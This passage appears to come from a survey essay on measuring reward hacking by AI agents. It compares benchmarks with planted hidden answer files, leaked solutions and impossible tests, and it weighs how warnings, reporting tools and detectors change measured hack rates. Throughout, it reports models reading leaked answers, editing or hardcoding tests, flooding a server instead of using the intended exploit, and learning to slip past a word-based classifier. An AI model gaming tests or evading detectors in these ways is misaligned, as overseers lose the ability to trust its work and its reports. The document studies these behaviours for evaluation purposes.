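The rate per attempted exploit measures the defences at least as much as the agent. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai and colleagues used a language model to help audit each run and score it for suspicion from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for a first step towards an exploit and 0.85 for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 submitted bypasses, so the success rate was 0%. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. That limit also assumes that the audit found every bypass, and Desai and colleagues warn that the audit would miss exploits that leave no trace.

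This rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *Incident-Arena* (2026), in which agents repair faulty systems, uses the same thresholds, but its lowest tier is "mostly actions that did not affect the outcome", such as probing for solution files. Including more of these actions in the denominator makes the defences look better even though they haven't changed.

### At least one hack in many chances

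Even a low rate can make a hack likely over enough runs. If the chance of a hack is p in each run, the chance of at least one hack in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per run, that chance reaches 63% after 100 runs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the formula to a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. The paper treats the daily chance of at least one as also roughly 1, but it is about 63%, because multiplying the number of queries by the chance per query is a good approximation only when the product is small.

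The formula also assumes that chances are independent, which is often false for reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden answer file and full memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The benchmark's main results are for sequences of three games, with a sequence counted as hacked if any of its games was hacked. By this measure, gpt-5-codex read hidden answers in 23.6% of sequences. That would mean it hacked 8.6% of games if the games were independent, but 23.6% if it hacked all three games in every hacked sequence.

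An agent's chance of hacking also differs from task to task. Suppose an agent hacks in 5% of runs overall. If it has a 5% chance on every task, ten runs of the same task will contain at least one hack 40% of the time. If it always hacks on one task in twenty and never on the others, the figure is 5%, however many times it repeats the task. Real agents can come close to this second pattern. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run that METR generated. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates a separate probability for each query and forecasts from the highest ones. Its forecasts are for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry.

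In Thaman's chains of one to seven dependent steps, the hack rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five, and then levelled off. If every step had the same independent chance of a hack, each added step would have raised the rate by slightly less than the one before. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more tempting when agents can no longer verify their own work.

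### Openings that are hard to count

The rate per opening should count every run that had an opening, including those in which the agent never found it. This makes the rate partly a measure of how well the agent searches. Evaluators could instead divide by the runs in which the agent found the opening, but an agent that goes looking for answers to copy has already shown some willingness to cheat. In an invented example, agents A and B each have 100 runs with an opening. A goes looking for hidden answers in 10 runs, finds them every time and uses them in 9. B comes across them in 80 runs during normal work and uses them in 16. A has the higher rate per opening found (90% against 20%), but B has the higher rate across all runs with an opening (16% against 9%).

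Reporting both figures is best, though some benchmarks don't allow it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* counts any reading of the hidden answer file as a hack, so it has no record of which agents read the answer but didn't use it.

An agent may also lack the skill to use an opening. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some need only a particular comment in the code, while others are hard for the best open models. A weak model could have a low rate per opening on the hard exploits without being any more honest.

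One way to check whether a model can hack is to ask it to. After EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen models on some of the exploits, the models hacked more on unfamiliar exploits only when explicitly asked to. GPT-OSS models hacked more whether or not they were asked. Runs without the request would have shown the change in GPT-OSS but not what the Qwen models had become able to do.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows that the distinction is useful, because differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance among systems with similar capabilities. However, it tested traits such as risk aversion, not reward hacking. The rate at which models hack when told to is only a rough ceiling on ability, since some still work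 honestly, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in *Terminal Wrench*.

Several openings in one task cause a different problem, because an agent that has used one doesn't need the others. If a task has three openings and the agent uses one in every run, its hacking rate is one third per opening but 100% per run. Since one hack is enough to pass, a run with three openings should count once in the denominator.

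Rates per hack type are harder to correct. In the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, when each model always chose its most likely output, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the test file in all of its hacks, while a 3-billion-parameter model always hacked by changing the target. Both models could have used either hack. The larger model's rate for changing the target was zero, but it might well have changed the target if the test file had been locked. To learn how readily a model uses each type of hack, evaluators have to make them available one at a time.

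Separating the types is still worthwhile, because one model can exploit the first type more often than another model does and the second type less often. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited planted bugs in 36% of game sequences and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8%. When the opening was a file with the opponent's private instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro read it in 34.3% of sequences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

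### Harm to users and the model's disposition

Anyone measuring how much reward hacking harms users has good reason to prefer the raw rate. Users are harmed by the hacks that occur in their work, and the number of opportunities to hack that the model passed up makes little difference to them.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measure model misbehaviour this way at OpenAI. They take past ChatGPT conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and count the replies that misbehave. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic. One behaviour they track is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. They can estimate how often it happens without knowing how many conversations gave the model a chance to do it.

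Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 but later observed 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to a change in what users asked. The same model, given similar conversations, hacked at very different raw rates in two settings meant to be alike. Benchmarks are built with much less effort to resemble real use, so they are likely to be an even worse guide to rates in real use.

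Even a raw rate from real traffic applies only to the kind of use in that traffic. The ChatGPT sample left out the coding agent Codex and all use through OpenAI's API, so we can learn little from it about hacking by coding agents. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its method's limit for rare behaviour at about one case in 200,000 messages, and warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model.

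A user deciding whether to accept a piece of finished work needs the rate per passing run instead. In the invented example, users of models A and B would encounter the same number of hacks per hundred requests, but they should check B's passing work much more carefully.

The raw rate is a poor measure of a model's disposition to hack because a developer can lower it without changing the model. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, the average hack rate across 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Users of the tighter environment would be better off, but the models had not become more honest. Evaluators need the rate per opportunity to compare two models or to predict what one will do in an environment with different flaws.

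Anyone who can estimate what share of real runs contain an opening can multiply it by the rate per opening to predict the raw hack rate in real use. This works only if the agent is as likely to exploit an opening in real use as in the test. Thaman's results on harder task variants make that doubtful. The variants offered the same exploits as the standard tasks, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The hack rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant on its own, but none of the 13 models hacked less on the harder variants. A rate per opening measured on easy tasks will therefore probably underestimate hacking on hard ones.

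## Rates measured where the openings are known

When evaluators plant an opening in every task, they know that every run had one without having to search for it. If they also record every use of the planted openings, the raw hack rate equals the rate per opening. That rate covers only the planted openings, and an agent may still exploit one the evaluators didn't know about.

### Games with planted files and bugs

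*Hack-Verifiable Environments* gives a general method for doing this. It puts a software wrapper between the agent and existing text games, such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The wrapper adds a mock file system, with commands for listing, reading, writing and decrypting files. All the agent's actions pass through the wrapper, which checks each one against a set of hacks that the designers defined in advance, so nobody has to interpret a transcript. Each hack is a function h(observation, action) that equals 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise.

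The designers defined four types of hack. In single-player games, the agent can read a file containing the solution, or inspect the game's source code and exploit a bug in it. The Wordle bug completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word, and the Tower of Hanoi bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can read the opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees each turn.

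The hack rate is the share of three-game sequences with at least one hack. The benchmark also reports a hack-free win rate, the share of games without hacks that the agent wins. This is meant to measure honest skill, but it probably overstates the skill of agents that hack when they are stuck. In an invented example, an agent that could win 50 of 100 games honestly hacks in 30 of the games it would have lost, so its hack-free win rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%.

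The table gives hack rates for five of the twelve models on the leaderboard, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Reads hidden solution | Exploits planted bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Writes to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
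| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Each model played five sequences of each game. GPT-5.4 exploited a planted bug in 7 of 25 sequences (28%) but a hidden solution in none of 55, so an evaluator who tested it only with hidden solutions would report that it never hacks. If the two rates were really equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

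GPT-5.4 is not unusual. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the rates for hidden solutions and planted bugs, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.08. The ranks for bugs are rough because there are so few sequences per model, but there is little sign that models that read hidden solutions more often also exploit bugs more often.

The leaderboard's overall score averages the four hack types with equal weight, so the ranking depends on which types the designers chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank as the most honest of the twelve models if the benchmark included only planted bugs, and last if it included only the chance to write to an opponent.

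Some flagged actions may also not be hacks. The prompt tells the agent that it has access to the user's files but doesn't say which ones are off limits. The researchers left this ambiguous on purpose, because real instructions are rarely complete. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. As evidence of intent, they point to agents that use the same hack repeatedly and to written reasoning in which agents call their actions a cheat or an exploit. This evidence is convincing for agents that repeat a hack, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that opened one file once was hacking.

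### Leaked solutions in terminal tasks

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the same method to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A script copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called "admin" in the agent's environment, as if someone had left them there by mistake. Programs called file watchers recorded every time an agent read or wrote to the planted files. Five agents attempted each task under five prompts, for 2,225 runs, of which 2,183 finished.

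The prompts differ only in one added instruction. The general warning says the environment may include a "hacking vulnerability" and asks the agent to avoid it. The next prompt hints at an information leak. The last two forbid accessing solution or test files, or reading the contents of the admin folder.

| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Hint of a leak | No solution or test files | No reading of admin |
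|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers can ask an agent not to hack but usually don't know which flaws their tasks contain. For the four models other than Gemini, this warning cut the pooled hack rate from 33.2% to 17.6%.

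Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% (41 of 86 runs) to 59.8% (52 of 87) with the warning. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the warning backfired but much stronger evidence that it did not help. In one of these runs, the model considered whether the reference solution might be the forbidden vulnerability and decided that using it was "valid problem-solving".

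Gemini 3.1 Pro also hacked more often when the prompt forbade reading the admin folder than when it forbade using solution and test files. Naming the folder may have drawn attention to it, though this difference could also be due to chance. In its reasoning, GLM-5.2 interpreted the same instruction as prohibiting reading the files but not running them.

Roth and colleagues describe their benchmark as "sound but not complete", meaning that every flag corresponds to a real access to a planted file, but an agent can cheat without touching the folder, and the watchers won't record it. They conclude that their rates are lower bounds on true reward hacking. Their concern about missed cheating seems reasonable, since *Terminal Wrench* found that 14 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench were hackable without any planted files. A model that recognises the folder as bait may also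 behave better than it would with a real leak.

However, the rates are lower bounds only if every access is a hack, and some flagged runs are doubtful. Given no warning, Claude Opus 5 read one task's tests, matched its solution to them, and said so in its final report, offering to redo the work without the file. Roth and colleagues describe a README in the folder as a sign to stay out, but the text they print only explains what the solutions and tests are for. An agent may read the tests and still fail the task. If a hack has to pass the check and defeat the purpose of the task, the watchers may count some runs that are not hacks and miss others that are.

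### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) needs no watchers to detect cheating because its tests are impossible to pass honestly. A language model altered the tests for programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bug reports from SWE-bench Verified so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so a test might require f(2) to equal 5 when the task implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, an added test contradicts an existing one. The agent is told to follow the written task over the tests, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate.

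GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. All the tasks had contradictory tests, so the number of faulty tests can't explain the gap. On SWE-bench the agents could edit files, including the tests, while on LiveCodeBench they could only submit code and see which tests failed. But most of the cheating by OpenAI's models on the one-off SWE-bench tasks was code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, which GPT-5 could also have written on LiveCodeBench. Something else about the larger tasks, the prompt or the tools must have made GPT-5 cheat more often.

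Some passes are not clearly dishonest. Claude Opus 4.1 had to update a database tool that used outdated setting names, and the altered test required the tool to prefer the old names. The model complied and justified this as backward compatibility, which may have been an excuse or a misunderstanding. In their loosest prompt, Zhong and colleagues asked the agent both to follow the specification and to "pass all tests". The tests conflicted with the specification, so an agent that followed either one disobeyed half of that instruction.

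Some benchmarks contain faulty tests that nobody planted. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine programming problems from EvilGenie, a benchmark in which agents can easily edit the tests or hardcode answers. The checkers for these nine problems reject valid solutions or contain wrong answers. Eight models hacked in 23.6% of 360 runs, with rates for individual problems ranging from 2.5% to 77.5%. On nine comparison problems with sound checkers, the agents could cheat in the same ways but almost never did.

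Gomez's 23.6% covers only the eight models that qualified for the full experiment, so it is not an average for current models. The other six did not qualify because they hacked in less than 8% of their initial runs. If all fourteen had counted equally, the average would have been below 17%.

### Shortcuts that agents can ignore

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so it is also useful to know how often agents take shortcuts they don't need. Prasad and colleagues planted misleading patterns in machine-learning data that offer such shortcuts. In one task, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is the sum of a learnable pattern, an offset specific to that entity, and noise. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate each offset by averaging the entity's training values. These estimates don't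 help on the hidden test, which contains only new entities.

Across the seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi K2.5's rate was low largely because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and none of those 99 were classified as hacks. In the other 79 runs its rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

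The 57.1% may overstate how often agents knowingly did something wrong. Half of the runs used a prompt that asked only for the best score and did not say that the hidden test would contain new entities. Averaging a customer's past values is a sensible way to predict that customer's next one, so an agent could use the shortcut in good faith. In the other half of the runs, the prompt explicitly warned against relying on repeated entities, duplicates and leaks. The agents still hacked in 54.0% of those runs, which is better evidence that they were willing to break rules.

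*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers more than programming and data analysis, and five of its eight settings involve no coding. In one, the model records sales on the last day of a quarter. There aren't enough valid sales to meet its quota, and logging invalid ones to reach it counts as hacking. In a data-entry setting, one of the task files is empty, and the hack is to invent an answer without mentioning that the task is missing. Every model hacked in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

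Two of the settings give a hacking rate without showing which runs were hacks. In a customer-service chat, the model is supposed to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The simulated customers are either friendly or hostile. The hacking rate is the share of hostile customers who get no link minus the share of friendly ones who get none, with negative differences counted as zero. For example, if a model leaves out the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones (invented numbers), its hacking rate is 20%.

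This subtraction removes ordinary forgetfulness, but setting negative differences to zero biases the result upwards. Suppose a model forgets the link 10% of the time with both kinds of customer, and evaluators run 100 conversations with each. Its true rate is zero, but the measured rate will average about 1.7%, because chance differences above zero are no longer offset by those below it. This bias matters little for a model with a rate of 40%, but considerably more for one near zero.

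Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Hacking rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of this training uses code. Some of the increase may be due to skill rather than willingness, because the models often struggled with the data-entry task before this training, and a model has to be able to get through the task to hack it.

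### The same models with fewer openings

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* instead removes openings. Thaman copied common practice rather than planting flaws, leaving grading scripts and files of task information where the agent could read them. The flaws were the same for all 13 models, so different tasks cannot explain the differences between their rates. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the total number of openings is unknown, so these are not full rates per opening.

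The drop from 6.5% to 0.8% in Thaman's tighter environment came from four fixes, which left the agents' success rate almost unchanged (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Thaman also tested each fix alone:

| Fix | Hack rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Random file names or codes for intermediate results | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% | 36.9% |
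| Grader outside the agent's reach, with strict checks on format | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

If the four fixes worked independently, multiplying their reductions together would leave a rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate is somewhat lower, at 0.8%. This may be because an agent that finds one shortcut closed can take another, so fixing one flaw alone prevents fewer hacks than the number that relied on it. The benchmark doesn't test this directly.

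In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 problems from three large software projects, including Linux, and tried to close every route to the answers. Gui removed future versions of the code from each project's history, blocked the internet, and allowed the agents only to read and analyse files. Nearly every model still looked for the answers. The agents typically started with honest work. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for the later fix, then the history's raw storage for deleted versions, and finally the rest of the computer.

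None of these searches could succeed, so they are attempts without an opening and do not belong in a rate per opening. They show that a hardened environment can lower the hack rate without changing what the agent tries to do. But some of the attempts may be innocent. Gui's most serious category includes listing installed libraries and querying the package manager pacman, and one of the 20 tasks is to repair a pacman package.

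### Harder tasks

In most of these benchmarks, hacking was more common on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding puzzle by shuffling it more. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped tasks by how long they took to solve honestly, and Thaman found it when comparing easier and harder versions of the same tasks. The searches that Gui recorded were rare on easy problems.

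Prasad and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. The hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. They attribute the drop to the honest pattern being easier to learn from more data. The task with repeated entities did not follow this trend, perhaps because looking up the offsets still gave the best score no matter how much data the agent had.

By contrast, *ImpossibleBench* found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat its tests. That could explain the difference. In the other benchmarks, a harder task makes honest work more difficult, but a leaked answer stays as easy to use. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work can't pass at any difficulty, so a harder task mainly makes cheating more difficult. *Hack-Verifiable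 Environments* supports this explanation, because its agents used the answer file less often when the researchers made it harder to find.

If that is right, difficulty matters because it changes how much effort honest work takes compared with the hack. But agents may not always try honest work first. In Roth and colleagues' runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. The admin folder was in the agents' working directory, where they would notice it early, while Gui's agents had to search for something that might help.

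### Warnings, rules and permission to stop

The effect of prompts varies even more than the effect of difficulty. This table compares hack rates with and without a changed prompt or an added way to report a problem.

| Setting | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, GPT-5 | Strict instruction to stop and explain flawed tests | 92% | 1% |
| Contradictory SWE-bench tests, GPT-5 | Option to hand the task to a person | 54% | 9% |
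| Admin folder, four models without Gemini | General warning | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| Faulty checkers, eight models | One-line instruction | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| Faulty checkers, eight models | Written policy and a reporting tool | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Shortcuts in data, seven agents | Rule naming the shortcuts | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The largest reductions come from prompts that tell the agent what to do instead of passing the tests. This makes sense when the tests are wrong, because an agent that can't report them must either fail or cheat. But permission to stop can't explain the whole reduction, since in Gomez's experiment the reporting tool alone reduced hacking to 15.0%, while the written policy alone reduced it to 9.7%. The policy mainly reduced hardcoded answers, which fell from 50 runs to 12, while runs with edited test files fell only from 35 to 23.

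Agents solved 52.5% of the problems with both the reporting tool and the policy, and 50.6% with neither, so the tool did not simply lead them to give up. Gomez found no hacking in 98.7% of the runs in which an agent filed a report.

Models also respond differently to the same change. The option to hand over the task worked very well for GPT-5 but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that permission to skip an impossible task strongly reduced hacking by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on the others or slightly increased their hacking. With Prasad and colleagues' rule, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

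Other changes had very little effect on hacking. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and hacking stayed at about 56%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made only a marginal difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under that pressure.

These effects are large enough that a rate per opening describes a model only under a particular prompt. GPT-5's rates of 92% and 1% come from different prompts on the same problems, with the same contradictory tests. Comparing one model's rate under a loose prompt with another's under a strict one could produce almost any ranking.

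### One model on three benchmarks

Roth and colleagues ran gpt-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other benchmarks to see whether their own benchmark measured anything new. On their own, with the admin folder and no warning, the four models' hacking rates had been between 22.7% and 44.9%. The models hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2 of 100 samples each on EvilGenie.

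All three benchmarks give the agent a way to cheat on essentially every task, so the share of runs with an opening cannot explain this range. One likely reason is that honest code can pass most EvilGenie problems but none of the impossible ones. Gomez's results support this, since gpt-5.6-sol hacked in at least 8% of runs on the EvilGenie problems with faulty checkers, compared with at most 2% in Roth and colleagues' broader sample. Prompts may also contribute, because their wording can matter more than the model on *ImpossibleBench*, and Roth and colleagues don't specify which of that benchmark's prompts they used.

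The models also rank differently across benchmarks. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four with the admin folder but least often on *ImpossibleBench*, at 78%. The order on EvilGenie means little, because a difference between zero and two hacks in 100 samples could easily be chance. Four models are too few to establish how the benchmarks are related, but the twelve models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also rank differently from one hack type to another.

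Reading a leaked solution, exploiting a bug and satisfying a contradictory test seem to be at least partly separate tendencies, so a low rate on one is poor evidence of a low rate on another. They may still have common causes. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the average hack rate in all but one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 in all four of Thaman's task families. A change in training can thus make a model more likely to hack in many ways at once, even if no single benchmark can measure how likely it is to hack in general. A claim that one model hacks less than another is useful only if it specifies the hack type, the prompt, and whether honest work could have passed.

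## What a detector recognises

When evaluators plant an opening for a hack, they can log every use of it, as Roth and colleagues did with file watchers. On ordinary tasks, they have to recognise hacks from the submitted work or the transcript. A detector may recognise nearly every hack of one type and none of another, so a single recall figure is a poor guide to how many hacks it will find in a new set of runs.

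Let hₖ be the number of hacks of type k that a model commits, and cₖ the detector's recall on that type. Then

coverage = Σ hₖcₖ / Σ hₖ

Coverage is an average of the recalls, in which each type counts in proportion to how often the model uses it. (A run that combines two types can count as a type of its own, so that it enters the sums once.)

Coverage depends on both the detector and the model, since the model determines the weights. In Gomez's experiment with faulty checkers, for example, one detector flags every run with an edited test file, so it catches all the test edits and none of the hardcoded answers. With no policy or reporting tool, 35 of the 85 hacks that Gomez found were test edits, so this detector alone would have covered 41% of the hacks. With both the policy and the tool, 15 of the remaining 19 hacks were test edits, and its coverage would have been 79%. The detector, models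 and problems were the same, but coverage rose because the agents had mostly stopped hardcoding.

Both percentages are shares of the hacks that Gomez's detectors found. True coverage is a share of all hacks, and it could be lower because recall may be zero on types of hack that nobody has thought to look for.

### Word and command patterns

Detectors that search code or transcripts for fixed patterns need the least computation. They are fast and give the same result every time. Gui used a list of commands to recognise agents that were looking for later versions of a project's code, but acknowledges that programmers often use these commands in ordinary work.

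False alarms of this kind can greatly outnumber hacks. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) searched the runs of a small coding agent for suspicious actions, such as inspecting commits or editing test files. The search flagged 21.3% of runs, but a majority vote of three language models confirmed attempted hacks in only 2.5%. If both are shares of all runs, as the paper's other figures suggest, the vote dismissed about 88% of the flagged runs.

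Narrower patterns raise fewer false alarms but miss more hacks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an audit of 500 passing runs in which a language model judged 24 to be hacks. The word "Jackpot" appears in four of the 500 transcripts, and the judge flagged all four. Searching for that word would have caught 17% of the hacks the judge found, with no false alarms.

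A model can also learn to avoid the patterns. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model with a penalty whenever a classifier based on words and word pairs flagged its code. By step 240, 339 of 344 hacks scored below the classifier's midpoint of 0.5. The model was still hacking, but its code now contained few comments. A second classifier, not used in training, still flagged 96% of the hacks.

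### Held-out tests and edited files

Another way to catch hacks is to run tests the agent has not seen. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared this method with two others in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of 154 contest programming problems. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. They also flagged changes to the test files and had language models judge the final code. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

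The first two rows of this table cover the agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with counts calculated from the published tables. The last row covers only Codex and Claude Code.

| Detector | Hacks caught | Hacks missed | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to test files | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-5 judging the final code | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Half of the submissions that the held-out tests flagged were not hacks. Four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three were heuristics, which solve part of the problem and output a guess for the rest, for example by computing the answer for small inputs and printing 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues treat heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

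The held-out tests also missed half of the hacks. Three of the missed submissions had failed even the visible tests, because the agent hardcoded only some of the answers. These earned no reward, so a study of successful hacks could ignore them. The other four passed every test. In one, Gemini had edited the testing script to remove its time limit, although its solution was correct and would have passed anyway.

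Held-out tests cannot detect when an agent copies a correct solution, because the copied code works. They can also miss a shortcut in code that also solves the problem legitimately. In 150 of Jiang and colleagues' runs, the final code contained a shortcut but still passed the held-out tests. Nearly all of these programs had special branches for the visible inputs and a general routine that solved the held-out ones.

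Checking for changed test files found only one of the 14 hacks, because the other 13 were hardcoded answers. That is 7% coverage, compared with 41% in Gomez's baseline runs, which used newer models and only the benchmark's faulty problems. In all five false alarms, Gemini solved the problem, passed the tests and then deleted the test files, apparently to tidy up.

These figures probably overstate recall. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the flagged submissions but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every detector missed would count as an honest submission.

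### Language models as judges

The GPT-5 judge did best of the three. On problems with sound tests, it missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm. Both of its misses were on problems where the expected answer was wrong. The judge had only the problem statement and the final code, so code written to match the wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. It caught 10 of the 12 known hacks, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Gabor and colleagues expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large codebases, and *ImpossibleBench* found that judges performed much worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

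Final code also gives a judge little evidence of where the solution came from. The judge in the *K2-Horizon* audit had the whole transcript, the reference solution and the scorer's output. In four of the 24 runs it flagged, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's solution and tests from a public repository. In five others, the agent had used correct answers in the task's files, such as the version history, to build or check its work. A judge with only the submitted files could easily have missed these cases.

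Transcripts are often too long for people to read in large numbers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that searched the Cybench logs, built a tool to review them, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The tool gives three language models the transcript, the task's score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples and a general "other" category. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results count transcripts with an average rating of at least 5.

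Hamin and Edelman report the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the figure was 4.8%. Agents in that benchmark are supposed to attack a server through a specific vulnerability, but some overwhelmed it instead. GPT-4o, for example, sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

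Hamin and Edelman describe these percentages as lower bounds. People confirmed every successful case, which removes most false alarms, but CAISI acknowledges that the tool may have missed others. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewer models performed best when they had concrete examples of the behaviour to look for. No such examples exist for a hack that nobody has seen, so recall is probably lower for new types, which fall into the "other" category. CAISI partly addressed this by starting with "overzealous" reviewers, such as ones that flagged every successful solution that differed from the intended one, then refining the rules after people had read the results.

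A judge's results also depend on its definition of a hack. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so a solution can count as cheating even if the prompt didn't forbid it. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, but counting heuristics as hacks raises the rate from the same verdicts more than fivefold, to 25.3%.

The broadest test of judges is TRACE, which Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduce in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. It contains 517 transcripts, of which 249 contain no hack. The rest cover 54 types of hack in 10 broader categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several at once.

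Deshpande and colleagues describe the second result as detecting 63% of all hacks, but their Detection Rate is a macro F1 score, not recall. Macro F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are hacks) with recall, and averages the result over hacked and honest transcripts. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and a judge with no false alarms would score 45% if it found only an eighth of the hacks. GPT-5.2 may well have found more than an eighth, but its recall can't be worked out from the published score, so neither 45% nor 63% can be used as cₖ in the coverage formula.

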